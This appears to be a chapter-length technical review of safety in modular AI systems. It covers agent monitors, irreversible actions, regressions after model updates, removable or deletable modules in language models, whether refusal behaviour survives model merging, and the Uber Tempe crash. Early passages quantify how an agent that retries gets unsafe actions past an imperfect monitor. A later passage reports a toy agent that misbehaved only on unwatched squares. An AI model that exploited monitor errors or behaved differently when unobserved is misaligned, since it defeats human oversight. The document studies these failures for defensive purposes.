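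Agents also get more than one attempt. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries ten different unsafe actions will get at least one approved 40% of the time, and an agent that tries fifty will do so 92% of the time. This can happen without any harmful intent, because agents normally try again after a refusal. They propose that the monitor decide on the whole set of permitted actions before the agent proposes anything, and limit the chance that the set contains even one unsafe action. This is feasible for steering angles, but not for emails or computer commands, because nobody can list all the possibilities. For some jobs, a short list of approved recipients or commands would be enough.

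Wan and colleagues also prove that if two situations look the same to the monitor but call for different decisions, the monitor must get one of them wrong. Better judges cannot remove this limit. For example, a monitor that cannot tell forged invoices from real ones, and approves 90% of the real ones, will also approve 90% of the forgeries.

Monitors are still useful despite these limits. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes one that checks agents' changes to cloud computing systems before they are made. Software can guarantee that no change bypasses the check, even though each verdict is only probably right. Zheng and colleagues recommend this separation of a model's capability from its authority to act, but warn that a threshold chosen from test results is not a formal guarantee.

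### Actions that cannot be undone

For an agent, the recoverable region depends mainly on which actions someone can reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a file can meet all three if there is a backup, but sending an email fails the third as soon as someone reads it.

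Researchers rated 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions for editing files or making payments. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with help from an AI system, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

Reversible actions can still be hard to reverse cleanly. In tests with files, restoring the saved copy also erased another person's later changes. Merging the two versions kept that person's work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to decide how to resolve overlapping edits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversal is harder when several agents are working at once, because undoing one agent's actions may affect what the others have done.

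Developers have built good tools for reversing changes that stay inside a computer. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together, but keeps information from earlier attempts for the agent to use when it continues. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which agents make repairs in small batches and an "undo agent" can reverse a batch, depending on a severity score. But restoring a saved state cannot retract an email, a limitation that *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) acknowledges in its own method. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

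The usual fallback for an agent is to stop. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), an agent that handles equipment alerts takes no action when its checks fail, explains the problem briefly and calls a person. This works if stopping is safe at that moment. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a new insurer and has cancelled the old policy but not yet bought the new one. Stopping there leaves the customer uninsured. If the agent buys the new policy first, it can safely stop between the two steps, though the customer pays for a few days of double cover.

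Calling a person also has a downside, as the driverless car's needless stops did. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs with no attack on the agent, and their monitor would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. People who get that many requests may start approving them without looking.

Simplex fits best when an agent works on a separate copy of the files with no connection to the outside. The fallback is to restore the copy, so every state inside it is recoverable. The monitor only has to detect when the agent tries to send something out or apply its changes to the real system. As with the insulin dose, it has to assess those few actions before they happen, and many of them will also need a person's judgement.

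## An image-captioning pipeline: what repairing one module does to the rest

If a system has a verified fallback, a retrained network that turns out worse reduces performance but not safety. Most AI systems have no such fallback, so their developers need to know in advance whether repairing a module will improve the whole system. Building the better module just to find out is expensive. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues instead paid people to correct a module's output by hand. Their system wrote captions for photographs, which a single model can now do, but the experiment is still useful because they repaired each module separately and measured the effect on the final caption.

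### Repairs made by hand

The system's developers had trained its three modules separately:

1. The visual detector listed words for what a photograph showed, with a score for each. Its vocabulary was 1,000 words.
2. The language model turned those words into 500 likely captions, without access to the photograph.
3. The ranker compared the captions with the photograph and chose the best match.

Online workers rated the captions of 1,000 photographs on a scale of 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5. To simulate a better detector, workers removed wrong words from its list and added missing ones. For the language model, they removed captions that were badly written or made no sense. For the ranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The remaining modules then ran as before on the corrected output, and workers rated the new captions. The full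 set of repairs cost at most $1,850.

| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three modules | 86.9% |

Repairing the ranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the designers had expected to help most. Repairing the language model alone achieved little because most badly written captions had other faults too. The gains from repairing the three modules separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, while repairing them together gained 29.1, which suggests that some captions needed more than one repair. All these gains are close to the most developers could hope for, since a retrained ranker would rarely choose as well as a person.

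### Better input, worse captions

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, whether or not workers had also corrected the objects. The drops were only 7 and 11 captions in 1,000, which could be chance. But the average mark for language also fell, from 4.51 to 4.43, and individual photographs suggest why. In one, of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. The language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, a weakness that the detector's mistake had hidden until workers removed the computer and the model produced a caption about a person.

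Developers can also create this kind of dependence by tuning one module to make up for another's errors. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera module places people half a metre closer than they are. Engineers who find that the robot keeps too far from people might cut the planner's safety margin by half a metre. If someone later corrects the camera module, it will do better in its unit tests, but the robot will drive half a metre closer to people.

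Errors also can't always be attributed to one module. The caption for another photograph mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model used the word in an odd sentence, and the ranker selected that sentence despite the low score. Better output from any of the three could have prevented the mistake.

### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

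*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) had described the same problem at Google under the name "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model combines all its inputs, so a change in one alters how much weight the others should have. If one input has always been slightly wrong, the model has probably adapted to the error, and an unannounced correction will disrupt its predictions. Some teams also train a small model to correct the output of another, then a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any of them makes the whole system worse, which the paper calls an improvement deadlock. It suggests keeping a frozen copy of each input until someone has checked the new version, although the copy becomes outdated and someone has to maintain both.

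Retraining the later modules doesn't always solve the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes software for driverless cars in which one module estimated depth from a pair of cameras and others used the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A new depth module reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but when the researchers retrained the car detector to use it, the detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100. The new module was more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were.

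One of the two pedestrian detectors did much worse, with its score falling from 34.4 to 27.6. This was surprising because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. The score probably fell because the training examples included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier and harder to learn from. Training only on nearby pedestrians brought the score back up to 34.2.

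Developers could instead train all the modules together on the final result, but the modules may then stop doing their assigned jobs. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao and Srinivasan (2026) trained two language-model modules together, one to split a question into smaller questions and the other to answer them. The first module began putting the answer into the smaller questions. When they held it to its role, 86% of the accuracy gain disappeared. System tests had not revealed the change, and unit tests based on the original roles would no longer match what the modules were doing.

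### Backward compatibility

A new version of a model is backward compatible with the old one if it still handles correctly everything that the old one did. Overall accuracy does not measure this. Suppose that an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, while 3% of all cases become regressions. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
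| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update fixes 50 errors and introduces 30. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, propose two scores for such a change:

> Backward trust compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right = 870/900 = 96.7%
>
> Backward error compatibility = cases both versions get wrong / cases the new version gets wrong = 50/80 = 62.5%

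The error score is more worrying here because 30 of the 80 remaining errors are new, and engineers may have built the rest of the system to cope with the old version's errors.

Regressions occur even when nobody intends a change. Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model repeatedly on identical data, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples. On average, each new version failed on 5.5% of the cases that the previous one had got right.

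They also simulated a company that checks receipts for fake brand names such as "Nlke", spelled with an L. One module reads the characters and another compares the words with a list of known fakes. They retrained the first module on five times as much data, but mislabelled a quarter of the examples of some easily confused characters. Its average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but its accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. They estimated that the chance of missing "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%, so the fraud team would have caught fewer fakes even though the module was more accurate on average.

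### What compatibility costs

Developers can train a new version to avoid regressions by increasing the penalty for them. If *L* is the usual penalty for an error, the new penalty is:

> *L* + λ*L* if the old version got the case right, and *L* otherwise

With λ = 1, training penalizes a regression twice as heavily as any other error. Raising λ makes the new version more compatible, but can reduce its accuracy because training puts less emphasis on fixing old errors. Srivastava and colleagues tried the penalty on an image classifier whose new training data mixed up cars and trucks. The penalty improved both compatibility and overall accuracy, but the classifier still did worse on cars and trucks than it would have with clean data.

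Blending the weights of the old and new versions takes less computation. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found that this reduced regressions while keeping the gain in accuracy, and the blended model needs no more computation to run. But the two versions must have matching structures, so blending cannot help a developer who switches to a different kind of model. Combining the answers of several models also reduces regressions, according to *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), but the developer has to run them all.

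Another option is to keep the old version and send it the cases that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that could predict these cases in small open language models. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, it more often helped to compare the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer. No sign worked best for every task or every update. The method also requires running both versions and reading their internal probabilities, which companies selling access to closed models may not provide.

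### Finding the module at fault

Developers have to know which module failed before they can repair it. In *SETA* (2026), Chowdhury and D'Souza test a system of several networks without needing the correct answers. They add fog, noise or blur to a photograph and run the system again. Each module has rules for how far its output may change, and a test fails if any module breaks a rule. A module's basic score is the share of failed tests in which it broke its rules.

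Chowdhury and D'Souza applied this to a railway inspection system in which an object detector passes signs and signals to specialised classifiers. In fog, the blame scores were 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The researchers meant to rescale the scores to add up to 1, but the published scores do not, so they are more useful as a ranking than as shares of the blame. The method can also assign blame to the wrong module, because the detector's rules allow it to miss objects in fog, while a classifier is penalised if the detector stops sending it work. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores show correlation, not cause.

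Other recent methods change one step of a failed run and rerun everything after it, much as Nushi and colleagues did. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model writes the corrections instead of paid workers. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction to it turns the failure into a success. All three captioning modules could therefore be responsible for the blender error. This test helps in choosing a repair but does not identify where the error began.

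Asking a language model to read the record and name the faulty step works badly. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, puts the best accuracy on one benchmark at about 14%. Cases with several simultaneous faults are even harder. In *POIROT* (2026), which has agents audit each other, the best accuracy on such cases in a clinical system was 29%. A single language model acting as judge almost never identified faults in the agent that made the initial diagnosis, and usually blamed a later agent or found no fault.

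Misdiagnosing a failure can create another hidden dependence. *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for improving customer-service agents, warns against training a model to work around a broken tool. The method reruns failed cases, changing the model, its instructions and its tools separately, and records the cause as "multi-cause or unknown" if it cannot be isolated.

### Replacing the language model inside an application

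In many applications, the central module is now a language model rented from another company. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what happens when OpenAI's customers move to a newer model. They asked three models the same 900 questions, 50 times each, to separate real changes from random variation. A question counted as improved or regressed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test.

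| Update | Type of question | Change in average score (percentage points) | Questions improved | Questions regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

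Almost all of the last drop in the score came from formatting. When Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format, the score fell by only 0.04 points. Such differences can stop the next module from reading the output, even though a person might not notice them.

Unwritten expectations are especially likely to break when a model is updated. In tests of updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that large regressions were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left out as for those it stated. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. The developers had relied on something that nobody had specified, as with Ariane 5's trajectory.

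Careful testing can still make a replacement work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to replace the model in a customer-support service handling 5.3 million chats a month. The team rejected six of eleven candidates: two could not reliably produce the required format, three were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. They chose two of the other five and found that the old prompt worked about as well as the rewritten ones. But they compared overall rates of correct answers, which can hide regressions.

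Few developers seem to test model replacements carefully. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines public records of code changes that moved applications off retired models. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression test. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the provider had shut down the old model, though some of those applications were not in active use. Those developers could not return to the old model if its replacement caused regressions. The applications' error handling also hid some failures, as in a program for identifying animal breeds that kept answering "Golden Retriever" to everything.

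Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes came after the shutdown, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. Part of that difference may be because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which developers are more likely to plan for than a change of model name.

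## Language models with removable parts

A company that rents a language model can only replace the whole model, so every skill may change at once. If the network itself had modules, its developer might be able to retrain its programming skills or delete its knowledge of viruses without changing the rest. An ordinary network doesn't allow this because training adjusts all its weights on the same text, and a single weight may contribute to grammar, chemistry and politeness.

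Many large models have parts called experts, but these are not the kind of module this strategy needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, and a router chooses a few of them for each word. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped text by which experts such a model used to process it, and the groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Text on every subject contains prepositions, so every subject needs most of the experts. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject such as physics or history lowered exam scores by about 10 percentage points.

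They then trained a second model of the same size with one more rule, that all the words in a document must use experts from the same pool. Without any labels, its experts came to specialise in topics such as health, US politics and film reviews. Keeping a quarter of the experts now lowered the model's score by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The complete model scored slightly lower than the ordinary one on four of the five sets of tests, by at most 1.9 points. The ordinary model still did poorly with few experts even when they were chosen in a more sophisticated way, so the modular structure apparently has to come from training.

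Researchers have three main ways of building removable parts on purpose: adapters, experts trained apart, and regions of the network set aside for one subject. All three add weights to the layers of a shared network. In simplified form, a layer then calculates:

> output = shared(*x*) + *m*₁ · part₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · part₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the list of numbers arriving from the previous layer, and each *m* is 1 if its part is attached and 0 if it is not, though a router can also set values in between. The interface is *x*, thousands of numbers whose meanings nobody chose, so engineers cannot write a contract for it as they could for a map or a distance in metres. A part also cannot run without the shared network, so a unit test of a part tests the shared network with only that part attached.

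### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of weights that corrects a finished model. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the original weights stay frozen. Suppose that one layer uses a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Training produces two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the layer then uses:

> *W* + *BA*

The thin tables contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Removing them restores the original model exactly, so an adapter is easy to roll back.

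Combining adapters is harder. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model with 800 million weights on general text that left out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then trained an adapter for each of the four subjects. With one adapter attached, the model performed about as well on that subject as a separate model trained with the subject included. With all four attached, performance fell in every category. This may be because each adapter had learned to correct the frozen model without the other three attached, but the researchers have no clear explanation.

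### FlexOlmo: experts trained apart

A part can hold more if it is a full-sized expert. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that lets organisations contribute experts without sharing their data. A newspaper could train an expert on its archive, lend it to the model and later withdraw it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Ai2 trains a model with 7 billion weights on public text.
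2. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward blocks, the part of each layer that processes one word at a time, and puts the copy beside the original.
3. The owner trains only the copy. The original blocks stay frozen, and so do the attention layers, which carry information between words. Because the frozen original is running too, the new expert learns to work alongside it.
4. The owner also trains a short list of numbers, *r*, that describes the text the expert suits. It starts as an average over samples of the owner's documents.
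5. Ai2 places all the experts side by side and stacks their lists to form the router.

For each word, the router gives expert *i* the score *rᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*, where *rᵢ* is the expert's list and *x* is the incoming numbers. The score is higher when the two match, and the four experts with the highest scores run. The owners set *bᵢ* below zero because each expert was trained alongside only the public one and would otherwise be chosen too often over the other experts. To withdraw an expert, Ai2 deletes its blocks and its list, with no retraining.

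Shi and colleagues first tried this with the public model and three experts, for mathematics, programming and educational text.

| Model | Average score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| FlexOlmo without extra router training | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| Experts trained without the frozen original beside them | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 |
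| Ordinary mixture of experts, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 |

Most of the benefit disappears when the experts train without their frozen partner, because they become too different to work together in one network. Freezing the shared layers therefore serves as an interface specification. Testing a part alone can also be misleading. The programming expert averaged only 27.5 by itself, well below the public model, and would have failed general tests, but inside FlexOlmo it helped raise the programming score from 1.0 to 17.3.

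When the researchers removed the news expert from the full version, which has seven added experts, the model became worse at writing news, and its scores on other tasks barely changed. They guarantee that removing an expert removes its data, because no other expert learned from that data, but they don't guarantee that the model loses the ability to write news.

### Replacing one expert

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. They built experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. FlexOlmo's frozen layers worked badly at these stages. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with them and 46.4 when training could also change the layers that handle word input and output. Reinforcement learning, which rewards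 correct answers, needed changes to the attention layers as well.

Each expert therefore came with its own version of the shared layers, and the researchers averaged these versions when they merged the experts. Averaging works, but deleting an expert from the merged model leaves its contribution to the shared layers in place, so FlexOlmo's guarantee about data no longer applies.

Replacing the programming expert with a better one raised the programming score from 33.4 to 49.9, and replacing the mathematics expert with a better one raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2. No other category fell by more than half a point in either case. These scores are averages over whole categories, so performance on particular questions could still have worsened. The merged model averaged 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything.

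Chat performance fell more, from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in the merged one, even though the merged model kept the original blocks frozen. Full retraining also lowered the score, but only to 43.2. Keeping an old part intact evidently does not preserve the behaviour it used to produce, because the layers around it have changed and other experts now contribute to every answer. Replacing the original model also means retraining all the experts, so in this kind of system only the added parts can be replaced quickly.

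### Confining a capability to weights that can be deleted

Developers can filter documents about a dangerous subject out of the training data, but they can't label them all, and the model may learn the subject from the ones they miss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that keeps the documents and controls where in the network the learning takes place.

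During ordinary training, a model predicts the next word, and an algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form:

> change in a weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

For a passage about viruses, the mask is 1 in a chosen region and 0 elsewhere, so training on the passage updates only that region's weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

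The method has an unexpected benefit, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once training on labelled passages has made the region good at predicting text about viruses, the region also helps predict unlabelled passages about them. The rest of the network then has less error to correct and learns less about viruses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this using stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After they deleted the region, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

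Roland and colleagues combined gradient routing with separate modules. Their model, GRAM, has one small module for each restricted subject in every layer:

- When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module both make the prediction. The module always learns from the result, and the core does so in about half of cases.
- When the text is general, the core learns. In about a fifth of cases, a randomly chosen module is attached as well, so that the core performs well with or without it.

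A single training run with four modules gives 16 possible models, because each module can be present or absent. Unlike the adapters, the modules worked together without loss, though the model had never trained with all four attached.

The next table compares the three studies. "Error" is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Subject removed | Effect on everything else | After further training on the subject |
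|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | 0.7 billion | Virology | Error rose by 1.94 on deletion, then fell to 0.03 above its old level after repair | Virology error still 0.18 above its old level |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Reaching the same general performance took 5–6% more computation | Full recovery after 350 steps |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Virology; also cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | Close to an ordinary model | Recovered about as much as a model that had never seen the subject |

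The 2024 result is the weakest. Deleting the region hurt the model's performance on general text even more than on virology, where the error rose by 1.69, and the model needed brief retraining on general text. After it was then trained for 20 steps on two virology documents, only a small gap remained between virology and everything else.

The 2025 result is much more convincing. Methods that try to erase a subject from a finished model tend to hide it instead, and with one of them, the model's knowledge of biology came back after 50 steps of retraining. After gradient routing, recovery took 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology text. The original training data contained about 137 million such tokens, so the model was learning biology almost from scratch. A model that had never seen any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps.

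GRAM is the largest test so far, but it is small by current standards. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter and 5-billion-parameter versions only once each. They measured prediction error but did not test whether the models could perform tasks. None of the models went through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That stage is a concern because it required changes to the shared layers in Morrison's work. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, calls the results preliminary and is not sure it will ever use the method in its products.

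Other researchers are dividing networks more finely. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) isolates what a model learns from each source. Its model averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, against 55.5% for an ordinary model. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) automatically groups the training text by meaning and divides the weights into separate blocks, so developers would not have to name the subjects in advance.

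### A module for misbehaviour

Richard Ngo, who doubted that Drexler's services would divide cleanly, has also suggested that developers might train an agent to misbehave in limited ways, so that it forms a module responsible for the misbehaviour, and then remove the module.

Cloud and colleagues ran an experiment close to this in a toy world, a grid of 25 squares. The agent was supposed to reach a square with a diamond and avoid one with a ghost. Its network had one expert for each destination and a gate that mixed their outputs. The researchers could identify the agent's destination only in some runs, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. When they could identify the destination, only the expert for that square learned from the result; otherwise, the whole network did. At the end, the researchers switched off the ghost expert.

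When the trainers watched 5% of the squares, the remaining diamond expert did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much watching. An agent trained only with rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts on watched squares but go to nearby ghosts on unwatched ones. This is good evidence for the most important part of Ngo's idea, that a module can collect misbehaviour the trainers never saw.

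The idea would be harder to apply in practice than in the grid, where walking to a ghost is entirely separate from walking to a diamond. An agent that misleads a customer uses the same knowledge of what people believe as one that explains a bill clearly. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the agent to behave coherently without the deleted expert, which it will not always do. The trainers also have to recognise some examples of the misbehaviour, and a kind unlike any they labelled might never enter the module.

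### Does safety behaviour survive a merge?

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Later changes can make the model less likely to refuse, even when they are unrelated to safety. The best evidence on merging comes from Morrison and colleagues, who averaged results from five safety benchmarks.

| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 51.3 |
| Original model with the safety expert alone | 94.6 |
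| All four experts, joined by a router | 94.0 |
| One model retrained on everything | 90.4 |
| Separate models merged by averaging their weights | 78.5 |

With a router, the model kept nearly all its safety behaviour. The researchers attribute the lower score after full retraining to later training in mathematics and programming, which erodes what the model learned earlier about refusing. Simply averaging the separate models' weights did much worse. When those models had also had long additional training in their subjects, the averaged model scored 9.1, but it could barely do anything, so the score is poor evidence about safety in particular.

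Even two versions of one model may not blend safely. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examined blends of a model trained to follow instructions and its base model. As the base model's share increased, scores on a test for toxic language fell to about the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat. The paper argues that such a blend is at least as safe as the base model alone, which anyone can already download. That is plausible for these two tests but is not a general rule, since nobody has tested the blended weights in every respect.

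Merging can also restore safety that a model has lost through extra training. *SafeMERGE* (2025) started with models that had become less safe after extra training on school mathematics or medical questions. Merging only selected layers of their adapters restored the safety behaviour with little loss of skill, and one model became less harmful than it was originally. An earlier study, *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), combined the versions of a model from before and after such training. Most kinds of harmful answer became rarer but some did not, and the best merging method differed between models.

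All these results are averages, or totals for broad kinds of harm, so they don't show whether two parts that each refuse a certain request could accept it when combined. Zhang and colleagues tested this for updates to an agent's harness. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that harmless components may combine to create unexpected weaknesses, and that the safety behaviour of merged models may be more brittle than that of models trained directly.

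### What a labelled part contains

Developers name these parts after their training data, and the name can be wrong in several ways. The mathematics expert is an example. Morrison and colleagues trained each expert twice, once only on its own subject and once with general instruction data mixed in, and measured the safety of the original model with that expert attached. The original model's safety score was 51.3 without any expert.

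| Expert | Trained on its subject only | With general data mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 72.7 |
| Programming | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| Tool use | 73.2 | 79.1 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 |

The "mathematics" expert lowered the safety score by 8 points or raised it by 21, depending on what else was in its training data. An engineer who replaced the expert and repeated only the mathematics tests would miss a change of that size in the safety score.

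A part can also contain less than its name suggests. The researchers removed news articles from the training text for FlexOlmo's public model, yet it scored 76.0 for writing news before they added any experts. The complete model scored 80.7. Most of the ability would therefore remain if the news expert were withdrawn.

Roland and colleagues express this overlap as a compute ratio:

> compute ratio = steps an ordinary model needs to reach the same error ÷ steps in its whole training run

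In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio for one deleted topic was 0.61, meaning that without the topic's module, the model predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through training. It could still do this because most of what it needed was ordinary English. A model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65, so deletion worked as well as filtering the training data, though neither removed all ability to predict such stories. The ratio for deleted subjects falls as models grow, but Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at those subjects in absolute terms.

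Absorption can also have the opposite effect and fill a part with more than its label covers. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined the word "California" to a single number inside a model. Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento became associated with the same number, although the researchers had not routed them there. This is useful if the unlabelled material is dangerous, but a virology module may also absorb some ordinary biology that a medical assistant needs. Where the same knowledge serves two purposes, such as making vaccines and making biological weapons, no division of the weights can remove one use and fully preserve the other.

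Developers therefore have to find out what a part does by testing the whole model with and without it, on much more than the subject it is named after. They can feasibly test all 16 of GRAM's combinations, but not all those of the 20-module version that Roland and colleagues also trained.

Cloud et al. and Wang et al. also suggest using labelled parts to monitor activity inside the network while it runs. If a model answered a mathematics question while its creative writing experts were highly active, someone could investigate. Neither team has tested this, and such a monitor would also depend on the labels. A question about viruses might cause little activity in the virology module if the rest of the network could answer it without that module.

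## Driverless cars: faults between modules and fleet-wide software fixes

The parts of a driverless car are easier to separate than those of a language model. Most makers have built the driving software as a chain of four modules, and the data they pass along has a plain meaning, such as "cyclist, 20 metres ahead, moving left".

| Module | Job | Usual test of the module alone |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds objects in the camera, radar and laser data and labels them | Engineers compare its output with recordings that people have labelled |
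| Prediction | Estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds | Engineers replay recorded traffic and measure how far the predicted paths are from the real ones |
| Planning | Chooses the car's path and speed | Engineers run it in simulated traffic and count collisions, broken rules and harsh braking |
| Control | Turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking | Engineers measure how closely the car follows a set path on a track |

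Developers then test the joined modules in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, at first with a person ready to take over. Good results at one stage may not carry over to the next. For example, a cyclist in a labelled recording is labelled as a cyclist throughout, but on the road the prediction module receives the perception module's labels, which may change several times a second. Combining the results for the separate modules also requires contracts and extensive testing, as in the braking-system analysis.

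### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and software. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to work out how the software had labelled Herzberg and the path it had predicted for her.

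| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still |
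| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road. The prediction module needs an object's earlier positions to work out which way it is moving. Uber's software discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label, so after each change it treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assumed that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

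At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, the plan no longer worked, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

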